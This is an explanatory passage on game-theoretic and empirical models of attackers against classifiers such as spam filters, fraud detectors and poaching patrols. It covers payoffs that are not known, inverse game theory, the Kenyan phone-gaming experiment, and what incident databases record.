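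Roussillon and Loiseau's model avoids this extreme because the defender prepares for the worst attacker but assumes that ordinary users behave as usual. They illustrated it with 284,807 card payments made by Europeans in September 2013, about one in 580 of them fraudulent. They replaced the real frauds with a modelled fraudster who chooses an amount, keeps it if the bank doesn't flag the payment, and otherwise gets nothing. The bank loses a fixed fraction of the amount when it blocks an honest payment.

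In equilibrium, the bank flags a payment of amount A with probability 1 − G/A, and never flags payments smaller than G. The fraudster then expects to gain G from any larger payment, because A × G/A = G. With a low G, the bank limits fraud but blocks more honest customers. When blocking an honest payment costs the bank 0.6% of the amount, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, so G is about €70. When blocking costs 7.4%, the bank flags the same payment only about 10% of the time, and G rises to about €630. The whole difference comes from the bank's estimate of its own costs, because the fraudster has the same goals and moves in both cases.

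### When a small error about costs is disastrous

In their model of strategic classification, Hardt and his co-authors assume that the decision-maker knows what it costs people to change their features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, asked what happens when the decision-maker is wrong about this cost and can choose a classifier only once.

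The classifier adds up weighted features and accepts anyone whose score is high enough. People can change their features, but larger changes are harder, and a table called the cost matrix specifies how hard it is to change them in each direction. A decision-maker with the wrong matrix misjudges how much people can change their features.

Their main negative result concerns any two cost functions with different matrices, however close. For any share ε up to one half, there is a population with two properties:

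- For each cost function, some classifier makes no mistakes.
- Every classifier that is perfect under one cost function gets a share ε of people wrong under the other, and every classifier that is perfect under the other gets a share 1 − ε wrong under the first.

The earlier example of a bank that lends to people with a credit score of at least 600 shows how the proof works. Raising a score costs 0.04 per point and a loan is worth 2, so applicants can gain up to 50 points. Suppose every unqualified applicant starts at 599 and every qualified one at 601. A cutoff of 650 then separates them perfectly, because the qualified applicants can reach it and the unqualified ones can't. Any other cutoff above 649 and up to 651 also works.

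If raising a score costs 0.05 per point, applicants can gain only 40 points and the cutoff has to lie between 639 and 641, a range that doesn't overlap with the one for a cost of 0.04. A bank that chooses 650 when the true cost is 0.05 rejects every qualified applicant, a share ε of the total. If it chooses 640 when the true cost is 0.04, it accepts every unqualified applicant, a share 1 − ε. When only one applicant in ten is qualified, this second mistake makes 90% of the bank's decisions wrong.

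Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do the same with many features. They place the two groups on parallel planes and spread each group across its whole plane, so only a boundary parallel to both can separate them. The decision-maker can then choose only the boundary's position. The planes are so close together that every position that works for one cost function fails for the other.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but most defenders would do better than its worst case, which requires people to be concentrated where the error changes the decision. If the bank's estimate of the cost were off by a tenth of a percent, the two groups would have to start within about a twentieth of a point of each other. Real applicants are spread along the scale. A bank that sets its cutoff at 650 when applicants can gain only 40 points wrongly rejects those who start between 600 and 610.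 If they make up 3% of applicants, the bank gets 3% of its decisions wrong.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also studied a more natural population, in which the two groups are equally common and the features of each form a round, bell-shaped cloud. Let m be the distance from the centre of each cloud to the best boundary, σ the spread of the clouds, and e the error in how far the decision-maker expects people to move towards acceptance. The wrong cost then adds

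Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

to the error rate, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Suppose m is two standard deviations. A decision-maker who knows the cost gets 2.3% of people wrong. Misjudging their movement by half a standard deviation raises this to 3.7%, which many operators could live with. Misjudging it by two standard deviations raises it to 25%.

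Misjudging the cost of changing a feature matters most when the true cost is low. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 and a feature costs 1 per unit to change. A person can then change it by up to 2 units before the cost exceeds the benefit, and a defender who estimates the cost at 1.01 will predict 1.98 units. If the true cost is 0.01, the person can change the feature by up to 200 units, but a defender who makes an error of the same size and estimates 0.02 will predict only 100. Small errors can also add up over many features. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's illustrations, the classifier's extra error climbs towards 50% as the number of features grows.

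This is a problem for spam models that penalize the sender for each added word. A sender can hide a whole novel in an email with almost no effort, so the true penalty is in the range where a small error has the largest effect.

### Why guessing low doesn't always help

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that a bank can also go wrong if, to be cautious, it assumes that raising a score is easier than it is and so overestimates how many points applicants can gain. Qualified applicants have to raise their scores to reach the cutoff too, and a cutoff set for people who can gain 50 points shuts them out if they can gain only 40.

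Spam filters are less exposed to this problem. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, legitimate senders don't change their messages, so a filter that can separate legitimate mail from heavily altered spam can also separate it from spam that is altered less. Overestimating how much spammers can alter their messages is therefore harmful only when the two kinds of mail overlap, because a stricter filter then blocks more legitimate messages.

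Mail providers also differ from the decision-makers in this theory because they can change their filters every day. The assumption of a single chance to decide fits public policy better, where a government may set the rules for a benefit once and keep them for years. But even a provider that can correct a mistake the next day has to deal with the spam that arrives before then.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to prepare for a range of costs instead of one. The decision-maker lists every cost function c that seems plausible, for example by giving a lowest and a highest price for changing each feature. He then looks for the weights β that solve

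minimise over β the maximum over c of R(β, c),

where R is an estimate of the error rate that is never too low on average. The attacker's motives are still unknown, but her costs have to lie within stated limits.

For any given classifier, a cost function matters only through the largest increase in score that it allows, which simplifies the computation. An algorithm can sort the training examples, check the few increases at which the estimated error can peak, and pick the one with the highest error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error under the corresponding cost function and repeats the search. A penalty on the weights, heavier for features that are easy to change, keeps the algorithm from getting stuck at a poor solution. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the remaining gap to the best solution.

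Suppose the bank's applicants are spread evenly around 600 and the cost could be anything from 0.04 to 0.05 per point. A cutoff of 645 then misjudges only applicants who start within 5 points of 600, whatever the true cost. A cutoff of 650 could misjudge applicants who start up to 10 points above 600. If all applicants start at 599 or 601, however, no cutoff is right for every cost in that range, so the bank can only choose the less harmful mistake.

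The guarantee also doesn't cover a true cost outside the range. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suspect that it would weaken gradually as the true cost moved further outside, but they haven't proved it. A wider range is more likely to include the true cost, but it makes the classifier more cautious and the calculation slower. Their work is theoretical and assumes that people respond perfectly to the classifier.

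### Doubt as part of the game

Few models in security allow for any doubt about the attacker. Collins and colleagues surveyed models of intrusion detection, long-running targeted attacks, defences that keep changing a system's configuration, and companies sharing information about threats. Of these models, 76% had only two players, and most required the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. The rest usually assumed that the defender knew how many attackers there were and what they could do.

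Collins and colleagues trace the problem to a change in how people use equilibria. Economists often use an equilibrium to predict where players will settle after each has adjusted to the others, and no player has to calculate it. A network defender has to calculate the equilibrium before acting on it, so he needs all the numbers, including the attacker's payoffs. Collins and colleagues found no intrusion-detection model that covered the case where the defender's estimates of those payoffs were bad.

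The survey's search terms covered network security, so it is only indirect evidence about spam and malware classifiers. It also didn't check the models against real attacks. But its finding fits the games described earlier, in most of which the defender knows the attacker's exact payoffs.

The main exception in the survey was the Bayesian game, which 12 of the papers used. Here the attacker has one of several possible types, each with its own payoffs. She knows her type, but the defender knows only the probability of each one, called the prior. Collins and colleagues found that such models of targeted attacks typically allowed only two possible payoff functions, which they considered too few.

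Suppose the operator in the two-template game thinks there is a 70% chance that B is worth 8 to the spammer and a 30% chance that it is worth 6. If he checks for A with probability 0.56, the first type of spammer sends B and the second sends A, so his expected loss is 0.7 × 2.80 + 0.3 × 4.40 = 3.28. If he checks with probability 0.63, both types send B and he loses 3.15, so he should choose the higher rate. If he were 90% sure of the first type, his expected loss at the lower rate would be only 2.96, and he should accept the risk of facing the second type.

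Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, brought this idea to machine learning by putting the learner's uncertainty about the adversary's goal into a prior. They also worked out when the game has exactly one equilibrium. In a regression problem, the learner predicts a number instead of a class. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives an example using wine data, where an adversary alters the measurements to push each prediction towards a value he prefers. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, note that if the learner is certain of the adversary's goal, the solution is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

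Roussillon and Loiseau's classification game also has types of attacker that differ in how much harm they can do with the same item. Suppose a small-time thief gains €700 from a stolen card payment, while a skilled one uses the same payment to take over the account and gains €2,100. Neither loses anything if caught. The bank sets a limit on what each type can expect to gain, say €350 for the first and €700 for the second. To hold them to these limits, the bank must flag the payment half the time for the first thief and two thirds of the time for the second. It can't tell them apart, so it uses the higher rate.

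There is one limit for each type, however many payments are possible. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the bank can learn good limits from labelled examples without knowing how common each type is. If the mix of thieves later changes, the average loss changes too, but no thief can expect to gain more than the limit for her type. The bank still has to know what each type gains from every payment. The limits would not bind a third type with larger gains than these two.

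### Simulating the attacker from the defender's side

A Bayesian game usually assumes that the attacker knows the defender's prior. The spammer would have to know that the operator puts the chance of the first type at 70%, and know that she knows he does. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) consider it often unrealistic. Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, solves the problem only for the defender. The defender writes down what he believes about the attacker's goals, abilities, beliefs and reasoning, and treats the attacker's decision as uncertain. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that ordinary risk analysis also takes one side's view, but can't represent an opponent who thinks strategically.

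In the two-template game, for example, the operator doesn't know what the spammer believes about his check rate. He guesses that she puts it between 50% and 70% and that B is worth between 5 and 8 to her, with all values in each range equally likely. He draws a belief and a value at random, works out which template a spammer with those numbers would send, and repeats this a thousand times. About 540 of the simulated spammers send A. Given this forecast, his best response is to check for A every time, which gives an expected loss of about 2.31.

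This is well below 3.33, but the defender has no guarantee. His forecast assumes that the spammer's beliefs don't depend on what he does. Once she notices that none of her A messages arrive, she will send only B, and he will lose 5 per message until he updates his forecast.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, used the method to build a spam filter. They started from Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted filter, which adds up the probabilities of the originals that the spammer would turn into a received message x′. In the new version, the filter's designer isn't sure which originals she would change, so each one gets a weight:

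P(x′ | spam) = Σₓ P(spammer turns x into x′) × P(x | spam).

To estimate the weights, a program simulates many spammers with randomly drawn payoffs, editing costs and attitudes to risk, and counts how many turn x into x′. If the designer knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs exactly, every weight would be 0 or 1 and the formula would match Dalvi's.

The hardest thing to estimate is how likely the spammer thinks each message is to be blocked. That depends on what she thinks the designer believes about her, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her beliefs, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping when there is no more information for modelling the next level. In practice, they centred her belief on the filter's estimate that the message is spam and added an adjustable amount of uncertainty.

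The test of the new filter used 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, and 54 words as features. A simulated spammer could add at most one word to each message. The simulation gave the spammer the true chance that each message would be blocked, and the designer's guesses about the spammer's payoffs were correct on average. Under this attack, the new filter classified more than 90% of the emails correctly, clearly more than an ordinary naive Bayes filter did. Its accuracy fell as the designer's uncertainty about the spammer grew.

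Surprisingly, it also did better under attack than the ordinary filter did on unaltered mail, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. Because the simulated spammers nearly always add a word, it lets through messages that look like undisguised spam, which carries the same risk as in Dalvi's filter.

Naveiro and colleagues then tested what happens when the designer is wrong about the spammer's beliefs. They randomly changed the spammer's estimate of how likely each message was to be blocked, and compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treated the original estimate as exact. When the changes were small, the two filters did about equally well, as long as theirs allowed for only a little uncertainty; allowing for too much made it less accurate. When the changes were large, the game-theoretic filter became less accurate, while theirs stayed above 89% accuracy. In a second test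 with a different pattern of changes, their filter stayed above 87%.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of how much a wrong attacker model harms the defender with and without an allowance for error, and the defender did better with the allowance. But the errors were mild. The changes went up as often as down, so the designer's guess was still right on average. The spammer also kept the same goal and the same list of moves, and all the attacks were simulated.

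The calculations also require a lot of computing. With 54 words there are 2⁵⁴ ways to alter a message, and the program has to simulate spammers for every original message that could have become the one it received. Limiting the spammer to one added word makes this manageable. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work by generating originals at random, simulating an attack on each, and keeping those that end up close to the received item. The method also works with other kinds of classifier. In one example, an ordinary malware classifier's accuracy fell from 69% to 53% when a simulated attacker could change one of its 76 features, and to 42% when the attacker could change four.

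Adversarial risk analysis lets a defender be uncertain about the attacker, but the defender still has to choose which range of values to consider. The operator who simulated a thousand spammers assumed B was worth between 5 and 8. If B is actually worth 12, the spammer sends B under every belief the operator considered, and the operator loses 5 per message.

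## Learning attackers' objectives from observed attacks

An operator who doesn't know what a spammer wants can try to infer it from what she sends. Biggio and Roli suggested something similar, correcting the models to fit observed attacks, but didn't specify a method. The general approach is called inverse game theory. The analyst starts with what a player did and looks for payoffs that would explain it, instead of starting with payoffs and calculating what the player will do.

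Mail providers already learn from attacks in a simpler way. Biggio and Roli describe honeypots, online services that their owners deliberately leave vulnerable to collect new spam and malware, and recommend retraining classifiers often on the samples collected. Retraining fits the filter to recent attacks, but it doesn't help the operator predict how spammers will respond to the retrained filter.

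*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses a simulation to compare repeatedly refitting a decision rule with calculating it from people's costs of changing their behaviour. The simulated people could change three behaviours to get a larger payment, and the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change. A rule fitted to people's natural behaviour had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded to it and 3,961 when people did. Refitting the rule to the new behaviour cut the error to 626, a second round cut it to 8.4, and after a thousand rounds it was 1.96. A rule calculated from people's true costs had an error of 1.94 from the start.

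Even a rough estimate of those costs helped. Estimates that were double the true values and ignored how the behaviours interact gave an error of 10.8, which two rounds of refitting reduced to 2.5. The researchers chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the gap means little. But the example does show why an operator might want to know attackers' payoffs as well as their latest tactics.

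To estimate attackers' payoffs, the defender would collect attacks along with a record of the filter running at the time. He would list what else each attacker could have sent and find payoffs that make her actual choice the best on the list. Before changing the filter, he would use these payoffs to predict her response and record the prediction. If she does something else, he has to revise the payoffs, the list of options, or his assumptions about what she knows and how she chooses.

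### What a spammer's choices reveal

Suppose template A is worth 10 to a spammer and template B is worth 8, and the operator doesn't know either number. He does see everything she sends, because users report the messages that get through. Call the unknown values a and b. When the filter checks for A with probability q, A earns her a(1 − q) on average and B earns her bq, so she sends B if

b/a > (1 − q)/q.

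At a check rate of 2/3, the right-hand side is 1/2. If the operator sees only B, he learns that B is worth at least half as much to the attacker as A. She would send the same messages whether B were worth 6 or 80, so seeing more of them wouldn't narrow the range.

Changing the check rate does narrow it, as the table shows.

| Probability of checking for A | She sends | B's value as a share of A's |
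|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | B | At least 0.50 |
| 0.58 | B | At least 0.72 |
| 0.54 | A | At most 0.85 |
| 0.56 | B | At least 0.79 |
| 0.55 | A | At most 0.82 |

Further trials would narrow the estimate toward the rate at which she switches, 5/9 (about 0.556), which gives a ratio of (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8.

The operator loses more during the trials because the attacker sends the more harmful template at rates of 0.54 and 0.55. If all four trials below 2/3 run for equally many messages, he loses an average of 3.70 per message during them, compared with 3.33 if he had left the filter alone. If he then settles on a rate of 0.59, which leaves a margin for error, he loses 2.95 per message and makes up the extra loss after about as many messages as the trials took.

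However many trials the defender runs, he learns only the ratio of the attacker's payoffs from the two templates, since payoffs of 1 and 0.80 would lead her to make the same choices as her actual payoffs. He also can't tell whether a client pays her an extra 3 for every message sent, delivered or not, because that adds the same amount to both templates. But this payment could determine whether she gives up when he finds a way to block both.

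Another spammer might be able to produce only template B. She keeps sending B as the operator lowers the check rate past 0.556 to zero, where the filter stops every copy of B and would let every copy of A through. Either she can't produce A, or it is worth nothing to her, or she hasn't noticed the change. If the operator announces the new rate and she still sends B, he can rule out the last explanation.

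The other two explanations predict the same messages today but different responses when somebody offers to sell her template A. If she only lacked the means to make it, she will buy and use it.

Real people also make mistakes, so they may not switch cleanly. Suppose the spammer follows the quantal response formula with λ = 0.4, where λ measures her sensitivity to payoffs. She then sends A 31% of the time at a check rate of 2/3 and 60% of the time at 1/2. Under the formula, the logarithm of her odds of sending A is

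λa(1 − q) − λbq.

The operator knows q and the odds, but not λa or λb. At a check rate of 2/3, λa = 4 and λb = 3.2 produce the observed 31%, but so do λa = 10 and λb = 6.2, which would make B worth 0.62 times as much as A instead of 0.8. The figure for the other check rate gives him a second equation, and only 4 and 3.2 satisfy both. He still can't separate λ from the payoffs, because a careless spammer with a lot at stake makes the same choices as a careful one with little at stake.

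In all these cases, the operator learns by varying the defence. A provider that kept the same filter for ten years would have plenty of evidence of what spammers send, but would know little about their objectives.

### Paying people to game an algorithm

Björkegren and colleagues came close to carrying out this procedure with real people in an experiment in Kenya. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps that set loan amounts partly based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built a similar app, recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it, and paid them to change how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app gave out cash instead.

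Their model of a participant closely resembles the sender in Brückner and Scheffer's email game. Each person has a natural level x₀ of some behaviour, such as the number of texts sent in a week, and moving to another level x costs ½C(x − x₀)². If the app pays β for each unit, the person does best by choosing

x = x₀ + β/C.

The researchers could therefore find the cost C by comparing a person's behaviour in weeks with and without a payment. If a payment of 2 cents per text leads someone to send 50 extra texts, C is 2/50 = 0.04. The operator in the two-template game learned only a ratio because he didn't know what a delivered message was worth. Here the researchers set the payment, so they could measure the cost in money.

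In control weeks, participants received 50 shillings and didn't have to change anything. In other weeks the app offered a reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. The app drew the amount at random, from a penalty of twice a base rate to a reward of eight times that rate, according to the online appendix of a newer version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Participants had to accept each week's challenge before they saw it, so its terms couldn't affect who took part.

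People who game a real lender have months to find the easiest methods. The researchers made up for this by running focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussing the methods with every participant.

The 2026 estimates imply these costs for a typical participant.

| Behaviour | C, in cents | Cost of ten more than usual in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
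| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | $3.02 |

It makes sense that sending texts is easier to change than receiving calls, since a person can send a text alone but needs somebody else to call them. In Brückner and Scheffer's games, by contrast, every feature is equally hard to change. People also differed in skill, and by the 2020 estimates a person at the 90th percentile found these behaviours 2.5 times as easy to change as a person at the 10th.

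Some of the estimates are absurd if read as costs. One value of C implies that raising the share of time a participant spent near the research centre by one percentage point would cost over $900 million. The payments had no measurable effect on where people spent their time, and the formula can represent that only with an enormous C. Perhaps participants couldn't rearrange their week, or didn't understand the offer, or there were too few of them to reveal a small effect. The operator likewise can't tell why a spammer never sends A.

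The researchers also asked people hypothetically what it would take to change their behaviour, which is much cheaper than paying them to change it. For seven behaviours used in the final decision rules, the costs implied by the answers differed by a factor of about 1.5, while the costs found in the experiment differed by a factor of about 100. Rules built on the survey costs would still have helped with guessing income. When people know the rule, the researchers' model predicts an average error of $3.88 for an ordinary rule, $3.64 for one based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. For guessing intelligence, the survey costs brought no improvement.

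In the last part of the experiment, the researchers used the measured costs to predict how people would respond to new rules. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they earned a high income. Some participants faced an ordinary rule, and others faced one adjusted to account for gaming by relying less on behaviours that are easy to change. Some also saw the exact formula, with sliders for working out how much they would be paid. In the 2020 version of the paper, disclosing the formula lowered predictive performance by about 23% for the ordinary rules and about 8% for the adjusted ones.

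This is better evidence than the email experiments, because people responded to the very rules under test and the researchers had already measured participants' costs separately. But even before anyone had a reason to game the rules, phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income between participants, so there was little accuracy to lose. The researchers also assumed that the cost was quadratic, as in the email games.

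The participants were volunteers who had agreed to let researchers watch their phones, and they could follow the incentives without fear of punishment. Spammers won't volunteer for control weeks, but a mail provider could still borrow the design by varying its filter's weights at random. In the simplest version of Brückner and Scheffer's game, the sender changes each word count by −w/ρ, which is the Kenyan formula with the filter's weight w in place of the payment and the penalty ρ in place of the cost. Brückner and his co-authors couldn't estimate ρ from old mail because nobody had varied the weights at random when it was sent.

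Suppose the provider raises the weight on "free" by 0.5 for a random half of its domains. If spam sent to those domains then averages 0.1 fewer uses of the word per message than spam sent to the other half, ρ is 0.5/0.1 = 5. This works only if spammers write separately for the two halves. If they send the same template everywhere, the provider will see no difference and wrongly conclude that they cannot change their words.

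The provider also has no equivalent of the Kenyan control weeks, because spammers have been writing to get past filters from the start. The 2026 appendix explains how to estimate costs when a rule is already in force, but the analyst still needs the rule's treatment of each behaviour to vary randomly, and the results depend more on the model being right. Honeypots could help a little. A spammer has no need to disguise mail sent to an unfiltered address, but most bulk mail that reaches such addresses has already been disguised to get past other filters.

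### Adjusting the classifier without learning the payoffs

An operator who only wants a good filter could skip estimating spammers' payoffs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner who deploys a classifier, sees the altered features that someone submits in response, adjusts the classifier and repeats. The learner never sees people's original features or their costs of altering them. What people submit is their revealed preference, economists' term for a preference shown in behaviour.

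The method makes small changes to the classifier, measures whether losses rise or fall, and moves in the better direction. Dong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on people's costs, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier. This comparison is demanding because it accounts for how differently people would have responded to that classifier.

One condition is that the learner's loss must be convex once people's responses are taken into account, so that it forms a single valley with no jumps. The two-template game violates this condition because the operator's loss falls as he lowers the check rate, then jumps when the spammer switches to A. An operator who only follows the slope can't predict the jump, but he can locate it if he has worked out the spammer's payoffs.

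Both approaches usually assume that people respond in their own best interest. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, modelled people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their studies with human subjects supported the idea that people respond this way.

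Such mistakes distort inferred costs. If a person thinks a feature has half its true weight, she will change it half as much as she would if she knew the weight, and an analyst who applies the Kenyan formula will conclude that changing it costs her twice what it does. The error shows up when she learns the true weight and her behaviour changes although her costs haven't. Björkegren and colleagues avoided much of this problem by telling participants exactly what each action would earn.

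### Poachers and patrol records

Conservation researchers have fitted models to poachers, who are breaking the law and trying to avoid detection. Poachers choose where in a park to set snares, and rangers, who can't patrol everywhere, choose where to look. Patrol records show where rangers went and what they found.

Many of the early models used a form of quantal response from *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013). The attacker scores each target by a weighted sum of its features, such as how well guarded it is and what it would yield. Fitting the weights to past attacks estimates what attackers care about, so this is a form of inverse game theory that allows for attackers' mistakes.

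Rangers find only some of poachers' snares, and they find more where they patrol more. Suppose poachers set ten snares in each of two areas, and rangers find eight in the area they patrol heavily and two in the other. Anyone who fits a model to the finds will conclude that poachers prefer the heavily patrolled area by four to one. Using records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, *CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models the probability of an attack separately from the probability that rangers notice it.

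*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) then compared 41 models on data from the same park. A set of decision trees, which sort places by a series of simple questions about their features, predicted attacks better than the models based on quantal response. In a month-long field test, rangers who followed the predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, though it is hard to say what they would have found elsewhere.

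*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports a better test. Over five months, rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometres, including areas where a later model had predicted a lot of snaring and areas where it had predicted little. They found more snares and snared animals where the model had predicted more snaring.

Researchers had nothing comparable for spam in the email experiments, which never tested the filters against live spammers. But decision trees, which contain no payoffs, were better at predicting where poachers would go. Such a forecast can rely on habits and geography as long as rangers patrol roughly as before. Payoffs should matter more for predicting where poachers will move when rangers change their patrols, but neither field test was designed to measure this.

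The correction for missed snares also works in the two-template game. Suppose the operator sees only the messages his filter blocks, and a spammer sends each template half the time. At a check rate of 2/3, the operator catches two thirds of the A messages and one third of the B messages, so A makes up two thirds of what he sees. Because he knows his check rates, he can recover the even split by dividing each template's count by the chance of catching it.

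The operator cannot make this correction for template C, because he has no check for it and so catches none of it. He would have to divide a count of zero by a probability of zero, which is consistent with any number of messages. Users' complaints and random inspections of delivered mail would reveal some of them. Without those sources, he will fit his model only to attacks that his filter can already catch.

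### What the incident databases contain

Researchers without access to a provider's records often use public collections of incidents. One is the AI Incident Database, which Apruzzese and colleagues searched for gradient attacks. Another is ATLAS, which the research organisation MITRE built with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and others to catalogue methods for attacking machine learning systems.

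Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analysed what they describe as 89 real-world attack scenarios. They took 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research papers, which adds up to 88. They broke the scenarios down into techniques and asked which ones occur most often, which stage of a system's development they target, and how defenders could prevent them. This breakdown is useful for listing the moves in a game-theoretic model.

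It is much less useful for estimating payoffs. The study's research questions don't cover what attackers earned, what else they could have done or how often they had failed before. A list of successful attacks can't show that an attacker preferred one method to another if nobody knows whether she had a choice. The operator can learn something from seeing only template B because he also knows that template A was available and how often the filter would have stopped it.

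The collections also contain cases with no malicious attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, counts an attack as real-world only if it happened outside academic research and somebody intended harm. It examines eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and finds that they often fail this test.

| Case | Who was behind it |
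|---|---|
| Malware disguised with text from an antivirus product's list of safe files | A third party, who disclosed the weakness |
| Copying a translation service by querying it | Academics |
| Face-recognition company's data and code left open online | A third party, who disclosed the weakness |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academics |
| Copying a commercial spam filter from data it left in emails | A third party, who disclosed the weakness |
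| Stolen photos and deepfakes used to pass a Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals, who took $77 million |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | A competitor, which denied it |
| Sound that defeats a voice-recognition lock | Academics |

The spam filter case looks much like a game from the research literature. The people behind it studied information that Proofpoint's filter attached to emails, trained their own copy of the filter, and used the copy to find messages that would get past the original. An analyst who fitted payoffs to their choices would be describing people who wanted to demonstrate a weakness. Raff and colleagues note that spammers would gain little from the method, since other parts of Proofpoint's system would still work.

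The tax fraud is the only case in which the criminals were clearly after money. Even in that case, the public facts include the total they took but not what they spent, how many attempts failed, or which other frauds they considered.

Eight cases are far too few to show what share of all incidents is malicious, and Raff and his co-authors chose some of them because the papers were prominent. They also left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, because they were interested in automated attacks on machine learning. Those cases may be the most informative about what attackers want, since a spammer who misspells words by hand is also choosing among possible moves. The phishing and malware campaigns of 2025 and 2026 described earlier show that malicious attackers aren't scarce, but researchers lack records of their choices that include the alternatives they had and the defence they faced.

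Mail providers and security companies are best placed to keep a detailed record of attacks, because they know which version of a filter judged each message and can see a sender's failed attempts as well as the successful ones. But they have good reason not to publish any of it, since knowing which attacks failed and why would help future attackers.

### Changing goals and deliberate deception

Even a complete record of attacks can mislead if it mixes attackers with different goals. Suppose a rented botnet works for two clients in alternate weeks. Template A is worth 10 to both, but B is worth 8 to one and 6 to the other. At a check rate of 0.58, the first client's messages all use B and the second client's all use A. The operator, who sees the same machines sending equal numbers of each, might wrongly infer a single spammer who values B at about 7.2 and so has no preference between the templates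 at that check rate.

The operator would discover the mistake when he tested his next prediction. If he raises the check rate to 0.60, the spammer he has modeled should send only B, but half of the messages will still be A. He has to sort the messages by client, perhaps using the products they advertise, and fit each group separately. If clients come and go faster than he can run his trials, the payoffs he fits will always describe clients who have already left.

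Attackers may also change their behaviour because somebody is studying them. Björkegren and colleagues cite research in which a census began asking about flat-screen televisions, and people then under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey to seem poorer. They also mention that when the authorities in Chile stepped up enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish, vendors learned how the inspections worked and got better at evading them. Similarly, each trial that the operator of a spam filter runs gives spammers information about the filter.

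A spammer who understands the trials might even pretend to care less about B than she does. Suppose again that A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 8. If the operator finds this out, he will lower his check rate from 2/3 to 0.59, and her average earnings will drop from 5.33 to 4.72 per message. She can prevent this by sending A when he tries a rate of 0.65, although A earns her only 3.50 and B would earn her 5.20. He then concludes that B is worth at most 0.54 times as much to her as A and goes back to 2/3.

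The deception lowers her payoff by 1.70 for each message she sends during the trial and raises it by 0.61 for each one afterwards. It is worthwhile if she expects to send about three or more messages after the trial for every message in it. The operator could make it a net loss by running longer trials, or by repeating them at times she can't predict.

A large spammer who sends much of a provider's spam could find it worthwhile to mislead the operator. A small spammer has little reason to try, because her few messages would hardly affect the operator's estimate, and she alone would make the sacrifice needed to mislead him while every other spammer shared the benefit.
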